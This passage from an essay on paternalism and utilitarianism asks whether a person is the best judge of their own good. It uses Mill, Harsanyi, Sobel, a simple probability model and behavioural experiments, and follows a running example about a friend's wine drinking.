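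Only Tom suffers in this case, but the principle still gives a utilitarian little reason to defer to him, since his loss counts as much as anyone's. As Mill's point about interest suggests, Tom has a motive to judge carefully because he will bear the loss, but that doesn't make his judgement correct. Anyone who thinks that bearing the loss entitles Tom to decide, whether or not he judges correctly, is relying on a right as well as on well-being.

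The *sole-responsibility* version gives Tom the decision because he will have only himself to blame. Its supporters say that autonomy consists in making your own choices and living with the results. Goodin replies with evidence that many people dislike responsibility so much that they will choose a worse outcome if they can avoid being blamed for it. Holding Tom responsible might therefore distort the judgement we are supposed to trust. Anna's judgement could be distorted too if she expected blame for bad advice.

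Goodin also objects that this argument would *make* people judge their own interests, whereas appeals to autonomy or self-respect support at most *letting* them do so. Tom could exercise his autonomy by asking Anna to decide how much he should drink. He would still be responsible for following her decision, just as British cabinet ministers traditionally accepted responsibility for policies whose details they had not worked out themselves.

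That leaves the *best-judge* version, which Goodin accepts only as an empirical generalisation. Each person is probably the best judge of their own interests usually, but not always. Goodin thinks the generalisation predictably fails for certain kinds of choice, such as those that depend on probabilities. But he also says that showing someone to be a poor judge doesn't settle whether anyone else would do better, which is what Bentham asked about the legislator.

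Even where people are the best judges of their own good, it may not follow that we should leave them to act as they like. Goodin points out that asking people about their interests and watching what they do can give different answers. Everyone might dodge the taxes that pay for roads and sewers, yet prefer paying along with everyone else to having no roads or sewers.

Some philosophers think that Goodin concedes too much. According to Sládeček's *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (2024), Jonathan Quong rejects the best-judge argument because other people can sometimes know better than we do, both about our goals and about how to reach them. Sládeček replies that critics of the argument tend to equate a person's good with health, productivity and the development of abilities. Other people may well know more about those, but they are less likely to know whether collecting stamps suits someone's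 character, or whether spending fifteen minutes a day counting blades of grass does a person good.

Sládeček defends first-person authority only over activities that harm nobody else, don't debilitate the person and don't take over their life. Sládeček admits that this domain is narrow and rather trivial. Tom's wine drinking probably falls outside it, since Anna's complaint is that it damages him.

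### Harsanyi and informed preferences

An economist might object that Goodin looks in the wrong place for facts about Tom's interests. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprints an essay in which John Harsanyi defends what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". On this view, Anna is wrong to think that Tom would be better off at evening classes if nothing in his own preferences favours them.

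Harsanyi doesn't take every preference at face value, because he thinks it would be absurd to help people get whatever they unreasonably want. He distinguishes two sets of preferences:

- **Manifest preferences** are those that people show in their behaviour. They may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions.
- **True preferences** are informed preferences, formed in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

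Harsanyi wants utilitarians to count people's true preferences. When we say that something a person wants is bad for him, Harsanyi can only take this to mean that it conflicts with what the person prefers at some deeper level.

This correction again gives an outsider like Anna some basis for judging Tom's good. Tom's true preferences are those he would have if he were ideally informed and clear-headed, so both he and Anna have to infer them. Tom has much better evidence about his own tastes, but Anna may know more of the facts, and she may be thinking more calmly than Tom if he has just opened a bottle.

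Suppose Tom hadn't realised that the wine was waking him at four in the morning, and Anna told him. If he then drank less, his manifest preferences would have moved closer to his true ones, and she wouldn't have overruled him. If he carried on, she could conclude either that he was reasoning badly or that he would prefer wine to sleep even if he were perfectly informed. She couldn't tell which from Harsanyi's definition, and he concedes that we often lack reliable information about other people's manifest preferences and have even less about their true ones.

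Outsiders can therefore claim to know Tom's true preferences, but they cannot easily check whether they do. Louis XIV could have argued in the same terms that his subjects wanted to keep their religion, but that no fully informed person would want to burn for ever. Harsanyi insists that a person's own preferences ultimately determine what is good for them, but this protects the person only if those who claim to know the preferences have good evidence of what they are.

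### Sobel's proposal

Suppose Tom gives up wine and spends his evenings cataloguing the letters of a forgotten poet. He finds the work exhausting and doesn't enjoy it, and nobody will ever read the catalogue, but it matters more to him than his comfort. Anna might be right that he would be better off doing something else, and he might agree, but he could still say that she had misunderstood what he cares about.

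Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that better information can't remove this kind of disagreement. He asks whether you would rather have 10,000 acres of rain forest preserved or receive an important boost to your career. A fully informed person could choose the forest without thinking that it would make her own life go better. This creates a dilemma for utilitarians who define well-being by people's preferences:

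- If they count all her preferences, then by definition she benefits more from the forest than from the promotion. Nobody could ever knowingly sacrifice their own well-being for something else.
- If they leave some preferences out, her well-being no longer covers everything that matters to her. It then becomes unclear why promoting it should be the only way to take her into account.

Sobel thinks utilitarians have to take the second option, and proposes the autonomy principle to deal with the result. Under this principle, informed people should decide for themselves which of their concerns count on their behalf when others weigh everybody's claims. They don't decide how *much* their concerns count, since anyone could then demand a larger share than others.

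He compares the alternative to a cheeky waiter. A customer orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if she ignored her health, and she says ice cream. He brings her ice cream and insists that he is only following her preferences. She expressed that preference but never agreed that he should act on it.

Sobel also gives a version of the compulsory self-benefit objection, in which someone alone on a desert island would have to do what is best for her even when she rationally cares more about something else. The autonomy principle avoids this result, and for the same reason it would let Tom continue his catalogue.

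The principle gives a different reason for deference. Mill and Goodin would defer to Tom because he is likely to be right about his well-being. Sobel would let him decide what to count even where it differs from his well-being, so showing that the catalogue makes him worse off wouldn't settle the matter. This means giving up the first premise of the argument for deference, that only well-being matters. Sobel accepts this and admits that some people may not want to call the resulting theory consequentialism.

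Sobel's principle gives less protection to a person who makes a mistake. *Autonomy Consequentialism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes deferring to people's ultimate preferences over one's favoured theory of welfare from deferring to their imprudent choices, such as putting a weak preference for pleasure now ahead of a much stronger preference about their future. The principle supports the first kind of deference. Sobel assumes that the people deciding are well informed and reasoning properly, so his principle gives us no reason to defer to Tom when he is neither.

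Some idealists would sacrifice their whole well-being for a cause. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it surely doesn't follow that others may ignore what happens to these idealists as long as the cause isn't harmed. Sobel calls this objection powerful and suggests an amendment under which people's basic needs might always count, and everything beyond those would be up to them. He also worries about people who leave out their own needs because their society has taught them that they don't deserve attention. Their preferences may not be fully autonomous, and if so, deferring to those preferences would only repeat what their society has done to them.

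### How the premise changes with the account of well-being

The best-judge principle is easiest to defend on a simple desire theory, where Tom's good is getting what he wants. Mill's two grounds for the principle are then almost unnecessary, but the principle amounts to little more than the claim that Tom wants what he wants. If his good depends instead on what he would want if he were informed, as in Harsanyi's theory, Tom can again be mistaken about it, and evidence matters.

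For hedonists, Tom still has the advantage of feeling his own pleasures, but his choices are a less reliable guide to them than they seem. Harsanyi rejects hedonism partly because people often care about things other than their own pleasure, such as whether a friend likes a present. Sobel notes that hedonists can accept this as long as they deny that these other things are part of well-being. But the more Tom cares about such things, the less his choices show what gives him pleasure.

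Mill's version of hedonism creates a further problem. When the experienced judges who rank pleasures disagree, he appeals to the majority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out. So even if Tom knows both wine and evening classes well and prefers the wine, he could be outvoted about which pleasure is better. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he is the best judge of his own good.

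On an objective-list theory, Tom has no special insight into what belongs on the list. In their introduction, Sen and Williams suggest that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. People under an oppressive regime may not dare to want freedom, or may never have had the experience that would make them want it. Asking them what they want would then be a poor way to find out whether they lack something important. Even so, Tom is often better placed to apply the list to his own life. If friendship is on it, he is more likely than Anna to know whether the people he has lunch with are really his friends.

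### A small model of disagreement

How much should it matter to Anna that Tom is usually the better judge? Suppose they each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether he would be better off drinking half as much. Tom is right with probability *p* and Anna with probability *q*. (These letters had other meanings in the earlier formula for speaking up.) Suppose also that neither person's chance of being right depends on whether the other is right. If they give different answers, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is Anna is

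*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

If Tom is right 80% of the time and Anna 70%, then in 100 such questions we would expect:

| | Tom right | Tom wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Anna wrong** | 24 | 6 |

Tom and Anna disagree 38 times, and Anna is right in 14 of these, or about 37%. If Tom's accuracy is only 60%, they disagree 46 times and she is right in 28, or about 61%. On a simple desire theory, Tom's accuracy *p* would be 1, so Anna would never be right when they disagreed.

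Anna is more likely than Tom to be right whenever *q* is greater than *p*, but that may not be enough to justify speaking up. In the earlier example, which counted the awkwardness of the conversation as a harm, speaking up did more good than harm only if she was right more than three times in four. To be right that often when they disagree, she would need an accuracy of about 82% if Tom's is 60%, and about 92% if his is 80%.

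In the model, Tom also has a reason to listen to Anna. If he is right 80% of the time and learns that she disagrees with him, his confidence should fall from 80% to 63%. He should still back his own judgement, but he has more reason to reconsider the question. This fits Mill's view that other people may press their advice on someone who remains "the final judge".

Anna's judgment is not independent of Tom's, because she gets much of her information from him. If he tells her that he sleeps well and he is mistaken, she will probably be mistaken too. Suppose Tom is still right 80% of the time and Anna 70%, but they are now both wrong 15 times in 100 instead of 6. Anna alone is then right 5 times and Tom alone 15 times, so she is right in only a quarter of their disagreements. The chance that they are right when they agree also falls, from 90% to 81%.

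Shared mistakes don't always favour Tom. If he is right 60% of the time and Anna 70%, and both are wrong in 12 cases out of 100, Anna is right in 61% of their disagreements. If both are wrong in 25 cases, she is right in 75%. Cases where both are wrong aren't disagreements, so more shared mistakes increase the advantage of whoever is more accurate.

Independence matters even more when several people disagree with Tom. If three friends, each 70% accurate and judging independently, all disagree with him, there is a 76% chance that they are right, even though he is more accurate than any of them. But if all three are repeating the same newspaper article, their agreement adds nothing, and the chance falls back to 37%. Tom's friends may agree only because they share one of Mill's general presumptions.

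A single figure for Tom's accuracy can mislead too, because his mistakes may be concentrated in certain kinds of choice. Suppose he is right 90% of the time about three-quarters of his choices, but only 50% of the time about the rest. His average is still 80%. If Anna's accuracy is 70% throughout, she is right in 21% of their disagreements about the choices he judges well and in 70% of those about the others. She can't tell from his average which figure applies to the wine.

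## What experiments show about choosers and outsiders

The accuracy figures in that model are hypothetical. Nobody can simply mark people's judgements of their own good as right or wrong, because philosophers disagree about what the right answers are. Psychologists and economists have measured narrower things, such as how well people predict their own feelings and how they use power over a stranger's choices.

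### Predicting one's own feelings

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested how well students could predict their enjoyment of a five-minute speed date. A student predicted better when she knew how much another student had enjoyed meeting the man than when she saw his photograph and profile.

In an experiment described in Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), 33 undergraduate women each predicted, on a scale from 1 to 100, how much they would enjoy a date with a man. Some first saw his photograph and a profile listing such things as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating of her own date with him. Each woman then went on the date and rated it on the same scale. The women who had seen only the other woman's rating made errors 49% smaller. Yet 84% of the women thought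 that a photograph and profile would help them more with a future date.

In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, and a peer used it to sort the writer into one of three personality types. Participants predicted how they would feel if they got the one unflattering type. Some read descriptions of all three types, while others read only how a fellow student had reacted to the unflattering one. The second group's prediction errors were 63% smaller.

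The researchers later repeated the result with a Korean sample, according to their grant report to the National Science Foundation. They also found that people expect a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, though the two are equally useful.

These are small experiments about brief events. The abstract gives a sample of only 25 for the speed dates, and a list of favourite films gives little information. More importantly, each woman made her own prediction in both conditions. The experiment compared two kinds of information a chooser might use, and the more useful kind came from someone who had been through the same event. Anna has no such report to give Tom unless she has herself cut down from a bottle a night.

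The method also depends on people reacting alike. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who led the research, predicted in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that if two random people ranked all human experiences, their lists would overlap by 99%. But he accepted that other people's reports are a poor guide where reactions vary widely. Nearly everyone would rather sleep well than lie awake at four in the morning, but people probably differ much more about how much lost sleep an evening's wine is worth, which is what Tom and Anna disagree about.

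People's own forecasts are also partly reliable. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 42 participants predicted how they would feel about the outcome of an offer they had made. On average, they predicted a happiness rating of 7.05 if the other side accepted, but actually gave 6.35. They also overestimated their reaction to a bad outcome, predicting 6.29 and reporting 5.78. A second study with 96 people gave similar results. So participants knew which outcome would please them but exaggerated how strongly they would feel. If Tom overrates the pleasure of wine and the pleasure of a good night's sleep to the same degree, he will still rank them correctly.

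*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* separates how far people's forecasts are from what they later feel from how well the forecasts track changes in those feelings. Someone's forecasts can be consistently too high or too low and still rise and fall with what they later feel. In the paper's first study, people's forecasts of their daily feelings did predict the feelings they later reported.

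### Letting a coin decide

Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, studied decisions with more at stake than a five-minute date by inviting people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a coin. On a website, they picked a question, such as whether to quit their job, end a relationship or go on a diet, and tossed a simulated coin. One side meant making the change, and the other meant leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later. The experiment collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year.

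The coin solves a problem with simply asking people how their decisions turned out. Those who quit their jobs differ from those who stay, so a difference in their happiness may have nothing to do with quitting. A coin makes the two groups alike on average. Many people ignored it, though. After six months, those whose coin had told them to change were only 21.1 percentage points more likely to have done so. Levitt therefore estimated the effect of changing as

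(happiness if told to change − happiness if told not to) / (share who changed if told to − share who changed if told not to)

After six months, the numerator is about 0.10 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Dividing it by 0.211 gives an effect of 0.476 points. This estimate applies only to people whose decision the coin swayed, and it is valid only if the coin affected their happiness only through that decision.

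If people judge their own good well, those who are torn between two options should on average do about equally well with either. For important decisions, that isn't what happened. The table gives the estimated effect of making a change, with standard errors in brackets:

| Decision | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| Important questions | 0.55 (0.50) | 2.15 (0.65) |
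| Less important questions | −0.07 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.19) |
| Going on a diet | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.15 (0.36) |
| Giving up drinking | −0.43 (0.51) | 1.15 (1.07) |

The important questions included quitting a job and ending a relationship, while the less important ones included dieting and drinking. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. Some of the individual estimates are hard to accept as stated, such as the estimate that quitting a job raised happiness by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3.

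People who went on a diet were about three-quarters of a point happier after two months, but by six months the estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant. For changes that people might not keep up, the surveys asked only whether they had tried, so this is the effect of starting a diet rather than of losing weight. The estimates for giving up drinking are too imprecise to support either Tom or Anna.

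Self-selection limits what any of this shows about people in general. Most participants came through the Freakonomics podcast, blog and social media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also having trouble deciding and were willing to consult a coin, whereas Tom isn't torn about his wine. Even if undecided people wait too long before changing, people who are content with a habit wouldn't necessarily gain by giving it up.

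The other problem is drop-out. Participants completed only 8,159 six-month surveys, about 36% of the number of tosses, partly because the experiment ended before some of them were due to take it. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who could report on them, and Levitt used these reports to check who was missing. On the important questions, 86% of those who had followed the coin answered the two-month survey, against 80% of those who hadn't. He calculates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour.

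It would have been worse if people who were told to change had replied mainly when they were happy, since that would have directly inflated the effect on happiness. The friends' reports gave no sign of this. Friends and participants also reported much the same gap in happiness between people who had changed and people who hadn't. But this check covers only the minority who named a friend, and they may have taken the experiment more seriously than the rest.

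### Choosing something other than happiness

A choice that makes someone less happy isn't necessarily a mistake. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues described pairs of options and asked people both questions in the title. In one pair, a job with higher pay left less time for sleep. The two answers usually matched, but there were systematic exceptions. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

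The choices were hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the predictions came true. Still, the exceptions resemble Sobel's rain forest case, and whether they count as errors depends on which account of well-being one accepts.

The same doubt applies to the coin tosses, because Levitt measured happiness. Someone who stayed in a dull job so that their children could stay at the same school might be less happy after six months and still think, with good reason, that staying was the right choice.

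### Removing other people's options

Outsiders have some idea of what other people value. In two experiments, *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* found that both older couples and younger people who didn't know each other well could estimate another person's preferences without just repeating their own. Greater familiarity was associated with more accurate estimates about lifestyle, but not about health. Anna's friendship with Tom might therefore help her judge how much he values his evenings, but not how he would weigh them against the health of his liver.

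Outsiders do less well when they can act on their opinions. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, brought 303 people into a laboratory in Cologne and let each of them decide which options another participant could have. Every option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. The table shows one of the four menus, alongside the average share of decisions in which outsiders withheld each kind of option across all four:

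| Option | Paid today | Paid in six months | Withheld (all four menus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.1% |
| Middle | €3 | €10 | 11.6% |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 | 32.7% |

Instead of removing an option, the outsiders could write the chooser a message or attach a warning to the option. Their own pay didn't depend on what the chooser got. Those who removed an option chose not to trust a chooser they could have warned. About 38% of the outsiders never removed anything.

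Most of those who did intervene meant well. In 65% of the rounds in which they removed something, they said this left the chooser better off, and in 26% they said it left the chooser worse off.

The outsiders seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, rather than wanting to protect people from present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what is immediately available. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this by delaying all the payments by a week in some rounds, so that no option offered immediate cash. The delay made the outsiders more patient when they chose for themselves, and they expected it to make the choosers more patient too. If they had been worried about present bias, they should then have removed options less often. They removed them slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

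Outsiders who intervened imposed the standards they followed themselves. The most patient of them let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, where the largest possible difference was €5. If outsiders had instead been trying to save others from an impatience they regretted in themselves, the least patient would have been the strictest.

Outsiders also expected other people to be about as patient as they were. Ambuehl and colleagues paid participants for accurate guesses about what earlier participants had chosen when nobody restricted them. The least patient outsiders guessed that others would take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient outsiders guessed. Because of this error, which psychologists call false consensus, patient outsiders often didn't realise how strict they were being. About 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people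 their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

The people who never removed an option were no better than the others at setting their own tastes aside. When the experimenters made them pick a single option for the chooser, their picks depended on how patient they themselves were about as much as everyone else's did. So if Anna keeps quiet about the wine, that is no evidence that her opinion of it is sound.

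She might also consider how much she drinks herself. When the experimenters asked participants about real policies, lighter drinkers were significantly more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

The outsiders did respond to what they learned about choosers. They let people who described themselves as impatient and happy about it take about €0.31 more on the day than impatient people who regretted it. Ambuehl and colleagues established that outsiders misjudged what other people would choose, and that their restrictions depended on this misjudgement and on their own tastes. The experiment doesn't show that the outsiders were wrong about what was good for anyone, since taking €6 to avoid a six-month wait for €15 may well be a mistake.

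### When outsiders know what the chooser would want

Mill thought outsiders should not interfere with competent adults who have the relevant information. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested whether people follow this principle. A chooser faced a choice between a safe sum and a lottery that paid nothing one time in five but paid €1 more than the safe sum on average. An outsider who knew the odds could let the chooser decide or impose one of the two options.

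In the first experiment, with 300 outsiders, the chooser either saw between zero and a thousand practice draws of the lottery or learned the exact odds. The more the chooser knew, the less often outsiders intervened. In the second experiment, with 600 outsiders, 22% intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8% when the chooser knew them exactly.

Grossmann also takes from Mill a rule for those who do intervene: they should impose whatever the person would have chosen with full information. To test this, some outsiders learned which option an uninformed chooser preferred when he knew the odds. In the model behind the test, an outsider values an option at

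*φU* + (1 − *φ*)*V*

where *U* is 1 if the outsider prefers the option and 0 if not, and *V* is the same for the informed chooser. On Mill's rule, *φ* should be zero. The estimate was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Outsiders did use what they knew about the chooser, but they gave their own tastes a good deal of weight as well. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since a simpler regression found no statistically significant effect of outsiders' tastes in this condition.

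Twenty-three interveners preferred the lottery and knew that the chooser would prefer it too, yet eleven of them imposed the safe sum. Grossmann suggests that they may have feared regret or guilt if the lottery paid nothing. That would fit Goodin's point that people accept worse outcomes to avoid blame, although 23 people are too few to settle whether this explains the result.

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, put a similar problem to more than 14,000 members of the American public. Each participant learned that another person was about to take an even chance of $10 or nothing instead of a certain $4. The other person had the odds wrong and would have preferred the $4 if they had known the true odds. Some participants could correct the mistake, and about 85% did so. Others could only take the choice away and hand over the $4, and about a third did. Whether the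 person had miscalculated or had received false information made little difference.

A second study found much the same results and added a group who had to pick one of the two payments for the other person. About 70% picked the $4. The other 30% or so picked the gamble even though they knew the person would prefer the certain $4, perhaps because the gamble was worth $5 on average.

From these answers, Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34.4% of Americans are libertarian paternalists, who want people to get what they would prefer but won't restrict their choices. Another 52.9% are welfarists, who will restrict a choice if they think doing so makes the person better off. About a third of the welfarists have a view of what is better that differs from the person's own preferences. Providing information is popular because libertarian paternalists and most welfarists can agree on it.

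This strongly supports telling people things they don't know, but the design made the decision unusually easy because participants knew for certain that the other person was mistaken, what the mistake was and what the person would want without it. Tom has already read the medical advice, and Anna can only guess whether he has made a mistake.

### Condemning self-harm as impure

Money is a fairly neutral subject, and people may react differently when somebody damages their own body. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Tainting the Soul*, showed American adults obituaries of people who had died by homicide or suicide. The more harm participants saw in a homicide, the more wrong they thought it was. For suicide, disgust and the belief that the act had tainted the person's soul predicted how strongly participants condemned it, but perceived harm did not significantly predict this. The pattern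 held whatever their religious and political views, and contradicted their own explanations of their judgements.

*Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* (Chakroff, Dungan and Young, 2013) covers a wider range of acts. People tended to see acts directed at oneself as relatively impure and acts directed at someone else as relatively harmful.

Suicide is very different from drinking a bottle of wine, and the obituary study found only correlations, which can't show that disgust causes the condemnation. But a utilitarian should take that possibility seriously, because disgust at what Tom does is not evidence that it makes his life go worse. Anna could test herself by imagining that the wine did him no harm, and if she would still object, his well-being is not her only reason.

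### Whether critics would do better

People who want to overrule choosers often cite research on how badly we predict our own happiness. At most, this research lowers our estimate of Tom's accuracy. It doesn't show that Anna is the better judge, since she is prone to the same errors about her own future and may also mistake her tastes for Tom's when she thinks about his.

None of these experiments compared a chooser's prediction with a critic's on the same question to see whose was closer. Levitt surveyed friends and relatives only after the coin had landed, so they did not predict beforehand which choice would turn out better. In a direct test, Tom and Anna would each predict how Tom would feel after three months of drinking half as much. A coin toss would decide whether he tried it, and researchers would compare the predictions with what he reported. Results from a few thousand such pairs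 would show when and on what subjects friends are worth listening to.

The speed-dating result suggests that, in the meantime, Anna could find someone who used to drink as much as Tom does and has since cut down, and let Tom ask them how it went. She wouldn't have to be the better judge to do this.

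## Telling harm to oneself from harm to others

The argument for leaving Tom alone assumes both that he is the best judge of his own good and that his drinking affects nobody else. Mill expected many readers to reject the second assumption, and he stated their objection in *On Liberty*. They would say that no person is "an entirely isolated being". A man who wastes his money harms anyone who lived on it and slightly reduces the community's resources. If he ruins his health, he fails the people who relied on him and may end up living on their charity. Even if he does neither, others may follow his example.

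Mill accepted most of this. He granted that the harm people do to themselves may seriously affect those close to them, "both through their sympathies and their interests", and may affect society at large to a lesser degree. So he couldn't define a self-regarding choice as one that has no effect on others, and had to specify which effects give other people a say in it.

### Stephen's objection

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer and later a judge, took the objection further in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), a book-length attack on Mill. Stephen thought that no act is purely self-regarding, because every act affects, or may affect, both the agent and other people. He compared separating self-regarding acts from acts that concern others to separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space, since every act happens in both.

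Stephen was a practical utilitarian. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), he valued liberty only as a means to the well-being of society, and preferred to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion case by case rather than follow any simple principle. He still wanted both law and public opinion to respect privacy scrupulously, and compared policing people's friendships and family lives to trying to remove an eyelash with a pair of tongs. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, was largely unimpressed by the book but thought Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*.

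Taken literally, Stephen's claim is hard to deny. If Tom buys a bottle, the next customer can't have it. But an effect that small doesn't give the next customer a say in what Tom drinks. Mill had already answered someone who claimed a say because of far more remote effects. The secretary of the Alliance, which campaigned to ban the sale of alcohol, complained that the trade in strong drink invaded his "social rights" by creating disorder, causing misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and surrounding him with moral dangers. Mill replied that this amounted to a right that everybody else should always act exactly as they ought. Stephen claimed no such right, so Mill's reply doesn't refute him, but it does show why being affected by a choice isn't enough to give someone a say in it.

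### Mill's sorting test

Mill never sets out his test as a procedure, but his discussion supplies one:

1. **Obligation.** Does the conduct lead the person to break a "distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody else? If so, it is no longer self-regarding, and others may blame them.
2. **Definite damage.** Does it cause definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to an individual or the public? If so, it again becomes a matter for morality or law.
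3. **Contingent injury.** Does it break no specific duty and cause no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the agent? If so, society should put up with whatever other effects it has.

The table applies the test to four of Mill's cases:

| Case | Where the test places it | What others may blame |
|---|---|---|
| A man spends so much that he can't pay his debts | Broken obligation to his creditors | Failing to pay |
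| A father drinks so much that he can't support his family | Broken obligation to his family | Failing to support them |
| A civilian gets drunk off duty | Self-regarding | Nothing |
| A policeman gets drunk on duty | Broken obligation to the public | Being unfit for duty |

In each case Mill blames the person for breaking an obligation, not for the self-harm that led to it. He says the spendthrift would be just as guilty if he had put the money he owed his creditors into the most prudent investment. Similarly, George Barnwell, who murdered his uncle to get money for his mistress, would still have been hanged if he had wanted the money to start a business.

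Anna can use this to check her own complaints. Suppose Tom borrowed £500 from her, spent it on wine and can't pay her back. If she would be just as annoyed had he spent it on piano lessons, her complaint is about the debt, but if she wouldn't have minded the lessons, it is about the wine.

The second step is less clear, because Mill doesn't say how large a risk has to be before it is "definite". If Tom were known to hit people when drunk, his drinking in company would presumably qualify as a definite risk. But a utilitarian has no obvious reason to treat definite risks as a separate category, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units of welfare is as bad, on average, as the certain loss of one.

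Contingent injuries raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If Tom's drinking will eventually cost each of a million taxpayers 0.00001 units, perhaps through shared medical costs, the total is 10 units, which is more than the four he loses himself. Mill doesn't say that such losses are unreal. He says that society can afford to bear them "for the sake of the greater good of human freedom", which is a judgement about costs and benefits, and he offers several reasons for it:

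- Society has had the whole of people's childhood in which to make them capable of rational conduct, so it has other means than punishment.
- Vigorous people rebel against attempts to force them to be prudent, and may do the opposite to show their spirit.
- When the public interferes in purely personal matters, it will probably do so wrongly. On duties to others, the majority only has to judge its own interests. On self-regarding conduct, it has to judge other people's, and often it doesn't even try.

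The English judge Patrick Devlin granted that one man getting drunk at home every night might be nobody else's concern, but asked what society would be like if half the population did it. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, answers that Mill ruled out certain *reasons* for interfering, such as disapproval, but never declared any area of conduct permanently off limits. If so many people were drunk that nobody could drive the ambulances, Mill could allow interference to prevent harm to the patients.

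Readers of Mill also disagree about whose conduct society may restrict. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* explains that some think he allows interference only with conduct that itself causes harm, while others think he allows it whenever interfering would prevent harm to others, whoever causes it. Suppose that closing wine shops at six reduced fighting among other drinkers. Tom has never hit anyone, but only the narrower reading would protect his evening trip to the shop. Utilitarians have reason to prefer the broader reading, because an injury is equally bad whoever causes it. But the narrower reading seems right about blame, since nobody could reasonably blame Tom for the fights, even if he had to shop earlier because of them.

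### Grief and bad example

Suppose Tom's drinking keeps his mother awake with worry. Mill says that a man who grieves his family through bad habits deserves reproach for unkindness or ingratitude. He says the same about habits that aren't bad in themselves, if they pain the people who share the man's life or depend on him for their comfort. Practising the drums in a small shared flat, for example, could be as inconsiderate as drinking there.

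The duty here is to show the consideration "generally due" to other people's interests and feelings. It gives way to more important duties and to what Mill calls "allowable self-preference". He doesn't say how much self-preference is allowable, and many family quarrels are about that. Tom's mother might worry just as much if he took up mountaineering, or grieve just as much if he left her church. If her distress were enough to make his conduct wrong, people with anxious relatives would have less freedom than everyone else. On a more moderate reading, Tom should take her feelings into account, perhaps by having a check-up and telling her the results, but may still drink what he likes.

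Mill is less convincing about bad example. He argues that anyone who thinks a habit does great harm to the person who has it should expect the example to put others off, because they see the painful consequences along with the misconduct. That may be true of a man who loses his job and sleeps in doorways, but not of Tom, who is never late for work and whose liver damage is hidden. His colleagues would notice that he enjoys his evenings, and might not learn about the damage for twenty years.

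Mill would have done better to answer that adults who copy Tom are also making their own choices. If two colleagues start drinking a bottle a night because of him, and each loses four units, a utilitarian has to count all twelve, including Tom's four. But if the colleagues know the risks, the case for leaving them alone is as strong as it is for Tom, and if they don't, someone could tell them about the risks.

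### Effects, interests and rights

Philosophers have tried to state Mill's distinction more precisely than he did. The traditional interpretation is that self-regarding acts affect no one else without their consent. As Ten points out, Mill can't have meant this, since he openly admits that self-regarding acts do affect others without their consent. This interpretation would also protect almost nothing except acts too trivial for anyone to want to stop.

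J. C. Rees proposed instead that self-regarding acts may affect other people but don't affect their *interests*. The clink of Tom's bottles in the recycling bin may upset an unusually sensitive neighbour, but that isn't enough to show that he has damaged her interests. Whether he has depends on standards about which effects matter. Rees thought that interests exist only where society recognises them, and the philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that this makes Mill's principle conservative and relative to each society. In a town where everyone recognised an interest in having sober neighbours, Tom's drinking would damage that interest, even though Mill wrote *On Liberty* to protect people from such majorities.

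Ted Honderich, in *Mill on liberty* (1967), offered an alternative meant to avoid the objections to both Rees and Wollheim. As Ten describes it, the test is whether an act violates what *ought* to be other people's interests, as determined by the principle of utility. The sober town would then have to show that recognising its interest promoted well-being. Ten objects that this makes the distinction between self-regarding and other acts redundant. To find out whether Tom's drinking is self-regarding, we would first have to find out what promotes utility, and we could have used that to decide whether to interfere without mentioning self-regarding acts.

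Other readers appeal to rights. Mill says that people must not injure certain interests of others that "ought to be considered as rights". On this reading, society may control only conduct that violates rights. But the reading may be circular, because Mill explains a right in *Utilitarianism* as something that society ought to protect a person in having. We would then need to know what society ought to protect before we could use the principle to decide what society may control.

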